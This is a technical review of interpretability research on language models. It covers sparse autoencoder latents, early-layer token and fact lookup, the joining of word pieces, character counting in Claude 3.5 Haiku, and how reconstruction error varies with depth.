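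The trend isn't universal either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest fall, 1.83, came at layer 1, and later layers had smaller effects. GPT-2 has the sharpest concentration of single-word latents, but the researchers tested only one of its layers, so they couldn't measure a trend with depth.

The choice of SAE mattered at least as much as depth. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, two SAE families each have a latent for "al", as in "et al." Removing one lowered the token's score by 0.38, and removing the other lowered it by 2.72. After a latent was removed, the token stayed within twice its original rank about 98% of the time with the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 71% for Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope. The Llama result suggests that other latents carried the same information. Cho and colleagues could not attribute these differences to the SAEs' activation function, which leaves other parts of the training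 recipe as possible causes. Finding an SAE latent for a word therefore doesn't reliably show how much the model relies on any single direction for that word.

### Four stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that transformers go through four stages. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy when the changes were to middle layers, but deleting or moving the first layer ruined their predictions.

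| Stage | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization, in the first layers | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to the last few tokens; deleting the first layer ruins predictions |
| Feature engineering, up to about halfway | Builds features of the context | Probes become more accurate, but the next token is still hard to read out |
| Prediction ensembling, from about halfway | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, peaking at about 85% depth |
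| Residual sharpening, in the last layers | Removes features and candidates that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is best thought of as an extension of the embedding. This is literally true of the first MLP in the Pythia models. Each Pythia layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives no attention output. Its output depends only on the current token, so a table with one row per token could replace it.

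The researchers call the four stages a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, since two stages can overlap. The results are also averages over many tokens, which may hide stages that occur at different layers for different kinds of token. Still, the account gives a reason to separate the first layer or two from the rest of the early third. It also implies that lookup continues for a while after attention begins, because the model is still identifying what the words are.

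### Joining pieces of words

Tokenizers split many words and names. GPT-2 receives "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian", and neither piece has the word's meaning. To recover that meaning, the model has to combine information about both pieces at the position of "tarian". Attention moves the information about "Liber" there, which requires picking out the right earlier token.

Kamoda and colleagues showed that much of this selection in GPT-2 small can be read directly from the weights, with no need to run the model. A head's attention depends on a score for each pair of current position $i$ and earlier position $j$. Since the input to the first block is a token vector plus a position vector, the score splits into six terms:

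$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the vectors of the two tokens, $W$ and $b$ are fixed for each head, and the $\sigma$s come from rescaling.

The numerator's first part, $e_i W e_j^\top$, depends only on the two tokens. For each head it amounts to a table of 2.5 billion affinities, one for every ordered pair. Each head works in 64 dimensions, so $W$ has a rank of at most 64 and can express the table only in compressed form. The highest scores still go to sensible pairs. When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring of all 50,257 candidates in head 7 are " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top-scoring tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

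Kamoda and colleagues then tested whether high-scoring pairs are common in web text, using AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40, because it mainly matches a token with other copies of itself. Two of the position terms add a preference for nearby tokens, so head 7 attends to tokens that are both close by and likely to belong to the same word.

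This explains how the model selects an earlier token, but not how it builds the word. Kamoda and colleagues say they have not found what switches the mechanism off for single-token words, which need no joining. Their decomposition also depends on GPT-2's learned position vectors, which many newer models have replaced with other methods.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the building step in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model. They took words that have their own token and fed them to the model in two pieces, using the intact word as a reference for what the model should end up with. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the two versions at layer 30. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

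These two words share their second piece, so any difference between them must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second block, counting from zero) closed an average of 53% of the gap across such pairs, more than any other single component.

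They also tested words that share their *first* piece, such as "folder" and "food", each split after "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because attention brought nearly the same information from "fo" in both cases. Copying the MLP's output at layer 1 closed 53%. So attention delivers a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece. The signal is quite weak. The three most important heads write vectors whose cosine similarity with the intact word's embedding averages only 0.053.

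Busigin and Pinter's scaling experiment doesn't settle whether the MLP retrieves a stored entry when the right key appears, as earlier work described. They argue against this description because the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, with no threshold, as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. But scaling the output tests how later layers respond to it. Even if the MLP retrieved a stored vector in an all-or-nothing way, gradually scaling that vector would still give a smooth curve.

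Longer words take more layers. Llama 2 7B has 80% of what it needs by layer 2 for words in two pieces, and by layer 6, or 19% of the way through the model, for words in six pieces. The pieces in between pass information about the first piece towards the last. Attention and the MLP divided the work in the same way in all twelve models, but the depth varied with how the model encodes position. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while those with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. Kamoda and colleagues had suggested that the first layer of GPT-2 might contain the main mechanism, but given this later result, it probably contains only the beginning.

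Early layers can also be used to predict whether the joining will work. A probe at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B predicted success at layer 30 with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in natural text. Here an early-layer measurement does carry over to much deeper layers, although it still predicts only a fact about a single word. Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as single tokens. This excludes most technical terms and most names, which matter particularly for recalling facts about people.

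### Giving the SAE its own lookup table

Token identity does not appear to be confined to the early layers of GPT-2 small, since SAEs in the middle of the model still use many latents to represent common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the latents in the public SAEs for this model mainly rebuild common single tokens, and almost 70% rebuild common pairs. They also looked through the first 21 latents at layer 8, which comes after two thirds of the blocks, and judged more than half to be uninteresting reconstructions of this kind. One responded to "told", and another to "recipe" and "recipes".

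They attribute this to the training data, in which the same few tokens and phrases recur. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead attributes it to the objective, which requires an SAE to reconstruct the activation at each token separately. The two explanations are compatible, because if every position counts equally and the same tokens recur, a latent for a common token reduces the error more than one for a rare idea.

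Their remedy is to give the SAE an explicit lookup table, so that its latents don't have to serve as one. The reconstruction of the activation $a_t$ at a token $t$ becomes

$$\hat{a}_t = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(a_t) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

The last term is a stored vector for that token, and the rest, including the encoder, is an ordinary SAE. Each stored vector starts as a scaled copy of the model's activation for the token with no text before it, and training then adjusts it.

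At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this *tokenized* SAE matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. It did better than a TopK SAE at every layer Dooms and Wilhelm tried, from 5 to 11, and its advantage did not visibly shrink with depth. They add in a companion post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, that it generally trained to the same quality about eight times faster and that the speed-up grew in deeper layers.

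They also ran a smaller test on Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. The table shows how much splicing in each SAE raised the model's prediction loss, as a percentage of its normal loss.

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | TopK SAE | TopK SAE with lookup table | Reduction in the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

Here the relative benefit shrinks with depth, but the table still removes about a fifth of the damage at layer 20. Dooms and Wilhelm trained these SAEs on only 70 million tokens and consider the results preliminary. They trained none below layer 5 of GPT-2, so they did not measure the layers where a lookup table should help most. At layer 0, the table would leave the latents only position to represent.

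The latents also seem to become more interesting once they don't have to store tokens. In a blind rating of 20 latents from each SAE, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a deep concept), the average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0 when the lookup table was added. However, the sample is small, and the two researchers did the rating themselves. One drawback reported in the post is that 10% to 50% of the latents in the tokenized SAEs for layers 5 to 10 were dead, usually more than in the ordinary SAEs.

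Dooms and Wilhelm considered the objection that token identity should matter less in larger models and deeper layers. They tested this on several models, including a Gemma model with about two billion parameters, by comparing the activation at the end of a prompt with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. At every layer, the prompt's last token (or a near-identical one) was the closest match more than 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 256,000. The current token therefore leaves a strong trace throughout the network.

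However, information can account for much of an activation without playing a large role in the computation. In GPT-2 small, the activation for the last three tokens alone is usually a good approximation to the activation for the whole text, but according to the post, this holds only for squared error. Replacing the real activation with the three-token version makes the model's predictions much worse. An SAE can therefore get much of its explained variance, even in the middle layers, from information that was already available at the input.

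## Have the lookups in early layers been reverse-engineered?

Calling an early layer a lookup table specifies which output goes with which input, but not how the weights store the entries or how the model retrieves the right one. The most thorough attempt to find this out for facts in a real language model is *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of five posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. After six or seven person-months of work, the team had found where a model looks up one kind of fact, but not how it does so.

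### From athletes' names to sports

Google DeepMind's researchers used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, because it was the smallest model that did the task well. Each prompt began with "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and then repeated the sentence for another athlete, leaving out the sport. The athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. From a larger list, the researchers kept the 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, so its accuracy on this set is 100% by construction. The set also includes some lucky guesses, since a model choosing at random among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

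The model has to combine a person's first and last names. It should link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without linking a "Michael Duncan" to any sport. To find where this happens, the researchers removed parts of the model and checked whether it still gave the correct sport.

The researchers started at the output. One attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the athlete's name and passes it to the end of the prompt. They multiplied this head's weights with the output vectors for the three sports to get a linear readout that needed no training and that they could apply at earlier layers.

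| Simplification (each row keeps the earlier ones) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace everything from layer 16 onwards with the linear readout | 98% |
| Remove the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards, and read out after layer 15 | 94% |
| Read out after layer 6 instead | 85% |
| Remove the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |
| Fix the attention patterns in layers 0 and 1, and test only two-token names | 86% |

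Accuracy rises in the last row because the set of athletes changes, not because fixing the attention helps. Removing attention from either layer 0 or layer 1 ruined the lookup, so both layers have to keep it.

The remaining computation is quite simple. The model adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname and passes the sum through the MLPs of layers 2 to 6. The sport can then be read out linearly. The whole lookup uses about 50,000 neurons in the first quarter of the model.

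### What the five MLPs might be doing

A single neuron can detect a combination of two names by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The result is 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team's first hypothesis was that each neuron serves several athletes and each athlete has several neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire for "Tim Jordan", but such errors should average out over many neurons.

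On this hypothesis, every neuron works directly from the names, so the five MLPs could run in parallel without hurting performance. Google DeepMind's researchers tested this by blocking the path from one MLP to another, and performance dropped, most sharply for paths starting at layer 2. The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year of his NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances.

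A third test asked whether the neurons that feed the readout detect the combination themselves. For a first name $A$ and a surname $B$, the researchers took a neuron's average activation $E$ with and without each name and computed

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

This quantity is zero if the neuron only adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it responds to the combination. In the median case, only about 23% of the combination's effect on the readout arose in these neurons' own nonlinearity. They were mostly passing on what earlier MLPs had computed.

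The second hypothesis was "hash and lookup". The first few MLPs would scramble each name, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike, and the later ones would map the scrambled names to sports. In its pure form, this hypothesis is also false. Scrambling should hide the sport until the lookup begins, but probes detected it steadily better from layer to layer, starting at 50% accuracy on the summed name vectors (chance is 33%). Scrambling should also affect known and unknown names alike, but the MLPs produced larger outputs for known names.

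One prediction did hold, which was that the early MLPs would not treat first and last names additively. If an MLP did, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. On a scale where 0 means that the averages are equal and 1 means that they differ as much as those of unrelated names, most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7. With shuffled weights they scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training had made them better at separating full names that share a first or last name. A weaker hypothesis, in which the early MLPs scramble names and also record something about the sport, therefore remains possible, though the researchers admit that it is extremely hard to falsify.

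The researchers did find one neuron, in layer 5, with a fairly clear role. It distinguished baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But even this neuron wasn't monosemantic, since it also fired on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links". The researchers concluded that they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal.

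### Does memorisation leave anything to explain?

The failure may have been unavoidable. In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's team distinguishes microfeatures, which apply to a single example (such as "is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share (such as "first name is George"). A task is pure memorisation if no macrofeature of the input helps with the answer. If one did, a learner could use it to guess well on new examples.

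If a network solves such a task, its intermediate activations can't represent useful macrofeatures, because there are none. We can still describe a neuron by listing its activation on every input (3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on), but this list is itself a lookup table. The team concludes that the circuit can't be interpreted in terms of meaningful intermediate steps, except by writing out the whole table.

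The argument is valid for pure memorisation, but the sports task is not entirely memorisation. Probes reached 50% accuracy from the names alone, perhaps because some surnames belong to one famous athlete and because a name can indicate where someone comes from. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but exceptions such as "children" have to be memorised. On this view, only the exceptions should be hard to explain.

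A bigger limitation is that the argument concerns only the meaning of intermediate steps. A programmer can explain how a hash table works in a paragraph, without listing its contents, even though the numbers it computes along the way mean nothing. Similarly, there could be a short account of how a network stores and retrieves arbitrary facts, as the team accepts. It mentions that each neuron might be a weak, independent classifier, with the network adding up their outputs. But the researchers knew of no efficient way to search through hypotheses of this kind, and each one they rejected had similar alternatives that were harder to test.

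The sports task shows how different the two kinds of explanation are. A table of 1,500 athletes with three possible sports contains about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. The five MLPs have about 262 million weights. Anyone can read the table in an hour or so, and would then know nothing about what the weights do. (The weights also hold a great many other facts, which is part of the difficulty.)

### Building a lookup from scratch

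In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) worked out how to set the weights of a new MLP so that it stores a chosen list of facts, instead of taking apart a trained one.

They treat a fact as a pair of vectors, a key $k_i$ (France) and a value $v_{f(i)}$ (Paris). An MLP $g$ stores the fact if its output scores higher with the right value than with any other:

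$$\langle g(k_i), v_{f(i)}\rangle > \langle g(k_i), v_j\rangle \quad \text{for every } j \neq f(i)$$

The output only has to match the vector for Paris better than it matches those for Rome, Madrid and the rest, which leaves room for compression. Picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, while a neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 5,120 input and output weights, so using a whole neuron for each fact would be very inefficient. Dugan and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of parameters that trained models need for $F$ facts grows in proportion to $F \log F$, the best possible rate.

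Their construction reaches this rate in two steps. An encoder maps each key to a short code, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. A decoder then expands the code into a full-sized output:

$$g(x) = D\,E\,\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot Ax\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices $G$ and $D$ are random, and $E$ adds up groups of neurons. Solving a system of linear equations gives the $A$ that produces the right code for every key. The resulting MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction, although MLPs trained in the ordinary way needed about 20 times fewer than these.

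The neurons in this construction have random gates and no individual meaning, as the memorisation argument predicts for stored facts. Yet one paragraph is enough to explain how the MLP works, because the list of facts is a separate input to the construction. So a pure lookup can have a short mechanistic explanation even without meaningful intermediate steps.

Language models may not use this recipe. Dugan and colleagues tested their MLPs in one-layer transformers, and had to modify the architecture first. In a companion post, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, they explain that they removed the residual connections and froze parts of the attention mechanism so that the transformer couldn't bypass the MLP or memorise the facts elsewhere. With those changes, they could replace a trained MLP with another that stored different facts. The transformer immediately gave the new answers, and its loss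 on other tokens rose by only about 3%.

A follow-up, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, gives a formula that seems to apply to real models as well. For a set of $F$ inputs $x_i$ on which the MLP's outputs are $y_i$, its output on any input $z$ is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\,K(x_i, z)$$

where $K$ measures how similar two inputs look to the MLP's neurons. In other words, the MLP compares the current input with each stored one and adds up the stored outputs, weighted by similarity. The formula is exact for any MLP, provided the inputs are varied enough. But for the same reason it can't reveal what a particular MLP has learned, because it holds equally well for a list of names the model has never seen. It wouldn't even apply to the 1,500 athletes alone, since it needs at least as many inputs as there are neurons, and each of Pythia's MLPs has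 about 10,000.

Garcia and colleagues also explain why storing a fact isn't enough to make it usable. In a transformer, attention delivers a noisy version of the key, so the right answer has to outscore the others by a clear margin. When they put fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer, recall remained poor until the smallest margin was well above zero. They analyze only a single layer and leave pretrained models to future work, but Pythia's lookup spans five MLPs that depend on one another.

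### Early neurons can be harder to read than middle ones

Neurons without a clear meaning of their own also appear in the early layers of real models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models for the neurons behind more than 100 features. They used sparse probes, which can draw on only one or a few neurons at a time.

The features included 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from their parts. Gurnee and colleagues found many early-layer neurons that fired for a compound but not for either of its words in other combinations. These neurons looked monosemantic until the researchers ran them on more text and found that they also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". However, adding the activations of three neurons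 that all responded to "social security" separated it almost perfectly from everything else, because the other phrases they responded to didn't overlap.

This arrangement suits short phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so phrases that share neurons never interfere. This property makes early layers resemble a lookup table, but it also lets the model spread each entry over many shared neurons.

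The middle layers had neurons that seemed to be reserved for one feature, usually a property of the whole text. In Pythia 1B, a neuron in layer 6 of 16 was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Other neurons responded to French or to patent documents. Such properties hold for nearly every token in a text and can occur together with many others, so interference from sharing neurons would do more harm. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other text almost unaffected. Doing the same in the largest model, which has about 524,000, raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

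For individual neurons, this reverses the simple story that early layers are easy to interpret and deeper ones are hard. It matters less for SAEs, which are meant to undo superposition. Part of the evidence is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues infer from neurons' large input weights and negative biases that superposition is strongest in the first 25% of layers, because they expect this pattern from an idealised model. They also stress that it is hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, since it may respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. Their French neuron, for instance, also fired on French names in other languages.

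### Do early layers only process nearby tokens?

Looking up names and compound words requires only the last few tokens. In the fifth post, Google DeepMind's team asked whether early layers do anything else. The researchers cut passages of ordinary text down to their last few tokens and measured the cosine similarity between the final token's residual stream in the shortened passage and in the full one. They first subtracted the average activation, so that a component shared by all tokens could not produce a high similarity.

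Keeping five tokens gave a much higher similarity than keeping only the current one, even after layer 0, so the first layer already uses information from neighbouring tokens. But the similarity was usually well below 1, even with ten tokens. It declined gradually between layers 0 and 10 and then roughly levelled off. The team describes this as a soft specialisation in local processing. The same curve also implies that, by this measure, most of the distant context has arrived by layer 10, about a third of the way through a 32-layer model, so early layers in this broad sense are not purely local.

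The result also depends on the token. With ten tokens of context, word fragments and less common words had almost the same activation after layer 0 as in the full text, while punctuation differed much more. The team suspects that at a fragment the model has to put the word together first, whereas at a comma or full stop it can immediately start collecting information about the preceding clause.

### Counting characters

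*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains an early computation in detail. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters, the line already had 42, and "aluminum." with its space needed ten more, so the correct next token was a line break.

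When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe after layer 1 could predict the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but that accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count as distance along one direction.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve is a good compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, 150 counts would be either too close together to distinguish or spread over an enormous range of vector lengths. Separate dimensions would use up 150 dimensions. A curve keeps neighbouring counts apart using only six dimensions, and the model can also rotate it.

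Interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Moving the activation to the position for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The explanation also covers the attention heads that build the count. Five heads in layer 0 produce a rough version ($R^2$ of 0.93), and heads in layer 1 refine it. For the first few tokens of a line, each layer-0 head attends to the previous line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to a number of tokens multiplied by four, the average token length, corrected when recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Later heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width, so these heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. The researchers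 did not work out how the model gets one width from several earlier lines.

Both this count and the sports lookup happen in early layers, yet only the count has a detailed explanation. The memorisation argument predicts this difference, because counting follows a rule that works for any text and so has meaningful intermediate quantities. But the two teams studied different models with different tools, which could also explain the difference.

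The count also fits poorly with the assumption that a feature is a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary, a crosscoder with 10 million latents, represented the curve with ten latents that are active over overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. Together they reconstruct the curve well, but someone examining them one by one would see ten separate features where the model has one continuous quantity. The researchers call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, found SAE latents with similar ranges, and found that their automatically generated labels often missed their role in counting.

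## How does reconstruction error change with depth?

An SAE's reconstruction error is easy to measure at every depth. If early layers are close to a lookup table, the error should start low and then rise. It does start low in most models with a reported curve. Beyond the first few layers the curves differ, probably in part because of how researchers measure the error.

### Two delta-loss curves with different shapes

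In *ScopeSAE* (2026), Zeng, Fu and colleagues report delta loss for all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. Delta loss was lowest at layer 3 (0.070) and highest at layer 15, the last layer (0.389).

The rise between these two layers is fairly gentle. Delta loss averages 0.080 over layers 0 to 4 and 0.124 over layers 5 to 14, so the probability of the correct next token falls by about 8% in the early layers and 12% in the middle ones. At the last layer it falls by 32%. Someone who had seen only this model's early layers would have been somewhat too optimistic about the middle layers.

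RouteSAE, a method that trains one SAE on several layers, gives some further evidence that early activations are easier to copy. For each token, a router picks which layer's activation the SAE should copy. The router is trained to lower reconstruction error, so it can favor whichever layer is easiest to copy. When Zeng and colleagues let it choose among layers 3 to 11, it picked layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens.

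He and colleagues found quite a different pattern in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. Their SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers. Performance dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4, then gradually recovered from layer 5 to the end. The best and worst layers are therefore both in the first fifth of the model, whereas in the Llama model the last layer is by far the worst.

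He and colleagues suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more strongly. They point out that the drop appears in both the residual stream and the MLP outputs, so it probably isn't specific to one site. They did not test the suggestion further. Busigin and Pinter found that similar models need a certain range of layers to join word pieces. The drop falls within that range, which may be a coincidence.

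The two models differ in size and training, and so do their SAEs. He and colleagues trained their SAEs on five billion tokens, about 50 times as many as Zeng and colleagues used, and allowed 80 or 160 active latents instead of 64. They also used educational web pages, while the Llama SAEs were trained on a broader collection. Any of these differences could affect how reconstruction error changes with depth, and neither study varied them at every layer.

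### Curves from other models

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) is mainly about how long latents stay active across a text. As a check, the paper also reports explained variance at many depths of five models, using SAEs that other groups had released. Explained variance was above 0.7 at every layer of every model and above 0.8 at most layers. The lowest values came from Llama-3-8B and from the second half of Qwen3-8B, where the paper used the Qwen-Scope SAEs. By delta loss, however, a smaller Qwen3 model looks worst near its beginning.

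Reconstruction error changes less sharply with depth in the SAEs for Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues plotted error against L0 at roughly evenly spaced layers of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and described the performance as consistent and smoothly varying. They did not single out any layer as best or worst.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at six depths of two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and varied L0. These models start from text with many masked tokens and fill them in over repeated passes, instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, shallow and middle layers reached a high explained variance with a moderate number of active latents, and deeper layers typically needed more to match them. SAEs with too few active latents also damaged the model's predictions more in deeper layers.

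The last curve comes from FlatASCEND, a 14.5-million-parameter model that predicts sequences of coded medical events, such as test results, drugs and diagnoses, rather than text. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained SAEs at ten points in the model, on outpatient records and on intensive-care records.

The paper describes both curves as U-shaped, with a low point at layer 6. Its numbers support this only for the outpatients, where explained variance fell from 1.000 at layer 0 to 0.848 at layer 6, then rose to 0.860 at layer 9. For intensive care, it was still falling, from 0.895 at layer 6 to 0.884 at layer 9. The comparison also slightly favours layer 9, because its activations had already gone through the model's final normalisation step. The perfect score at layer 0 is unsurprising, since layer 0 is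 the model's input.

The table compares these results. Layer numbers start at 0, and "uncentred" marks a variant of explained variance that tends to give higher values.

| Model | Site | Latents | L0 | Metric | Best layers | Worst layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 16 layers | Residual stream | 16k | 64 | Delta loss | 3 (0.070) | 15 (0.389) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned, 28 layers | Residual stream and MLP output | 16k, 65k | 80, 160 | Delta loss | 0 and 1 | 2 to 4 |
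| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 26 and 42 layers | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs | Several | Several | Delta loss | None singled out | None singled out |
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | Residual stream | Not given | Not given | Explained variance, uncentred | First half | Second half (above 0.7) |
| LLaDA-8B, six layers measured | Residual stream | 16k | Several | Explained variance, uncentred | Shallow and middle | Deep |
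| FlatASCEND, outpatients, 10 points | Residual stream | 3,072 | 16 | Explained variance | 0 (1.000) | 6 (0.848) |
| FlatASCEND, intensive care, 10 points | Residual stream | 3,072 | 16 | Explained variance | 0 (1.000) | 9 (0.884), of the four layers tabulated |

Two results from earlier sections fit the view that error rises with depth. Explained variance in GPT-2 small starts above 99% at the input and declines gradually, and the loss that Dooms and Wilhelm's TopK SAEs added in Pythia-1.4B doubled between layers 12 and 20. So the start of a model is usually the easiest part to reconstruct, but the worst layer may come near the beginning, two thirds of the way through or at the very end. None of these curves shows that SAEs stop working in the middle layers.

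### Why layers are hard to compare

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors tend to get longer with depth. Lieberum and colleagues report that activation norms in Gemma 2 vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. FVU corrects for this when researchers evaluate an SAE, but the training loss does not. Suppose the average squared length at one layer is 1 and the loss includes a penalty of 0.001 for each active latent. Using a latent then lowers the loss if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1% of the average squared length. At a layer whose vectors are 100 times longer, the average squared length is 10,000, so the threshold falls to 0.00001%. An SAE trained there with the same penalty would use far more latents. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each layer's activations to the same average squared length before training.

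Rescaling a whole layer doesn't help when a few tokens are much larger than the rest. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that some tokens, including the first one in every text, have activations 10 to 100 times longer than any other token's. If one token in 1,000 has length 100 and the others have length 1, the large token has a squared length of 10,000 and the other 999 have a combined total of 999. An SAE that copied only the large token and output zero for the rest would get an uncentred explained variance of 91%. One that copied the 999 ordinary tokens perfectly but had a squared error of 20% on the large one would get only 82%, even though it would be more useful.

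This happens in practice at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, where the very large tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore excluded every token whose squared length was more than 20 times the layer's median. This removed less than 1% of the tokens in each model. It changed explained variance a lot in Qwen3-8B, but by less than 0.03 in the other four models. Without the exclusion, a reader of the curve would have concluded that layers 6 to 15 were poorly reconstructed, even though almost none of the error came from ordinary text.

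Something similar might explain part of the odd curve for Qwen3-1.7B, whose residual-stream SAEs still explained much of the variance in layers 2 to 4, where performance dropped. We would expect both if the SAEs reconstructed a few tokens with huge activations well and ordinary tokens badly. He and colleagues don't mention filtering out such tokens, but they also don't report how large the activations in these layers are, so this is a guess.

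Cagnetta and Acevedo, as well as Wang and colleagues, use a second definition of "explained variance", dividing the error by the average squared length of the activations without subtracting the mean. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, an SAE with an FVU of 0.30 has an uncentred error of 0.15, so the same SAE has an explained variance of 70% under the first definition and 85% under the second. The size of the mean can differ between layers, so the two definitions can also give curves with different shapes.

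Delta loss avoids these problems, but it also depends on how later layers respond to an error. An error at layer 2 of a 16-layer model passes through 13 more blocks, while an error at layer 15 passes through none. Attention in the later blocks can spread an early error from each position to all later ones, and those blocks might amplify the error or partly repair it. Large errors seem to do more harm early on. When Zeng and colleagues set whole activations to zero at layers 3 to 11, removing layer 3 did the most damage for every token. Yet the SAE at layer 3 had the lowest delta loss. Either its errors were small or later layers limited their effect, and delta loss alone can't show which.

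Reconstruction error also depends on the site, but the evidence conflicts. In Gemma 2, Lieberum et al. found that delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for MLP or attention outputs, even though FVU was about the same. They suggest this is because a single MLP or attention output is only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it changes little. He et al., however, found that SAEs on attention outputs did worse than those on the residual stream in both Qwen3 models they evaluated. The two groups took the attention output at slightly different points, before and after its last matrix multiplication, which may or may not explain the difference.

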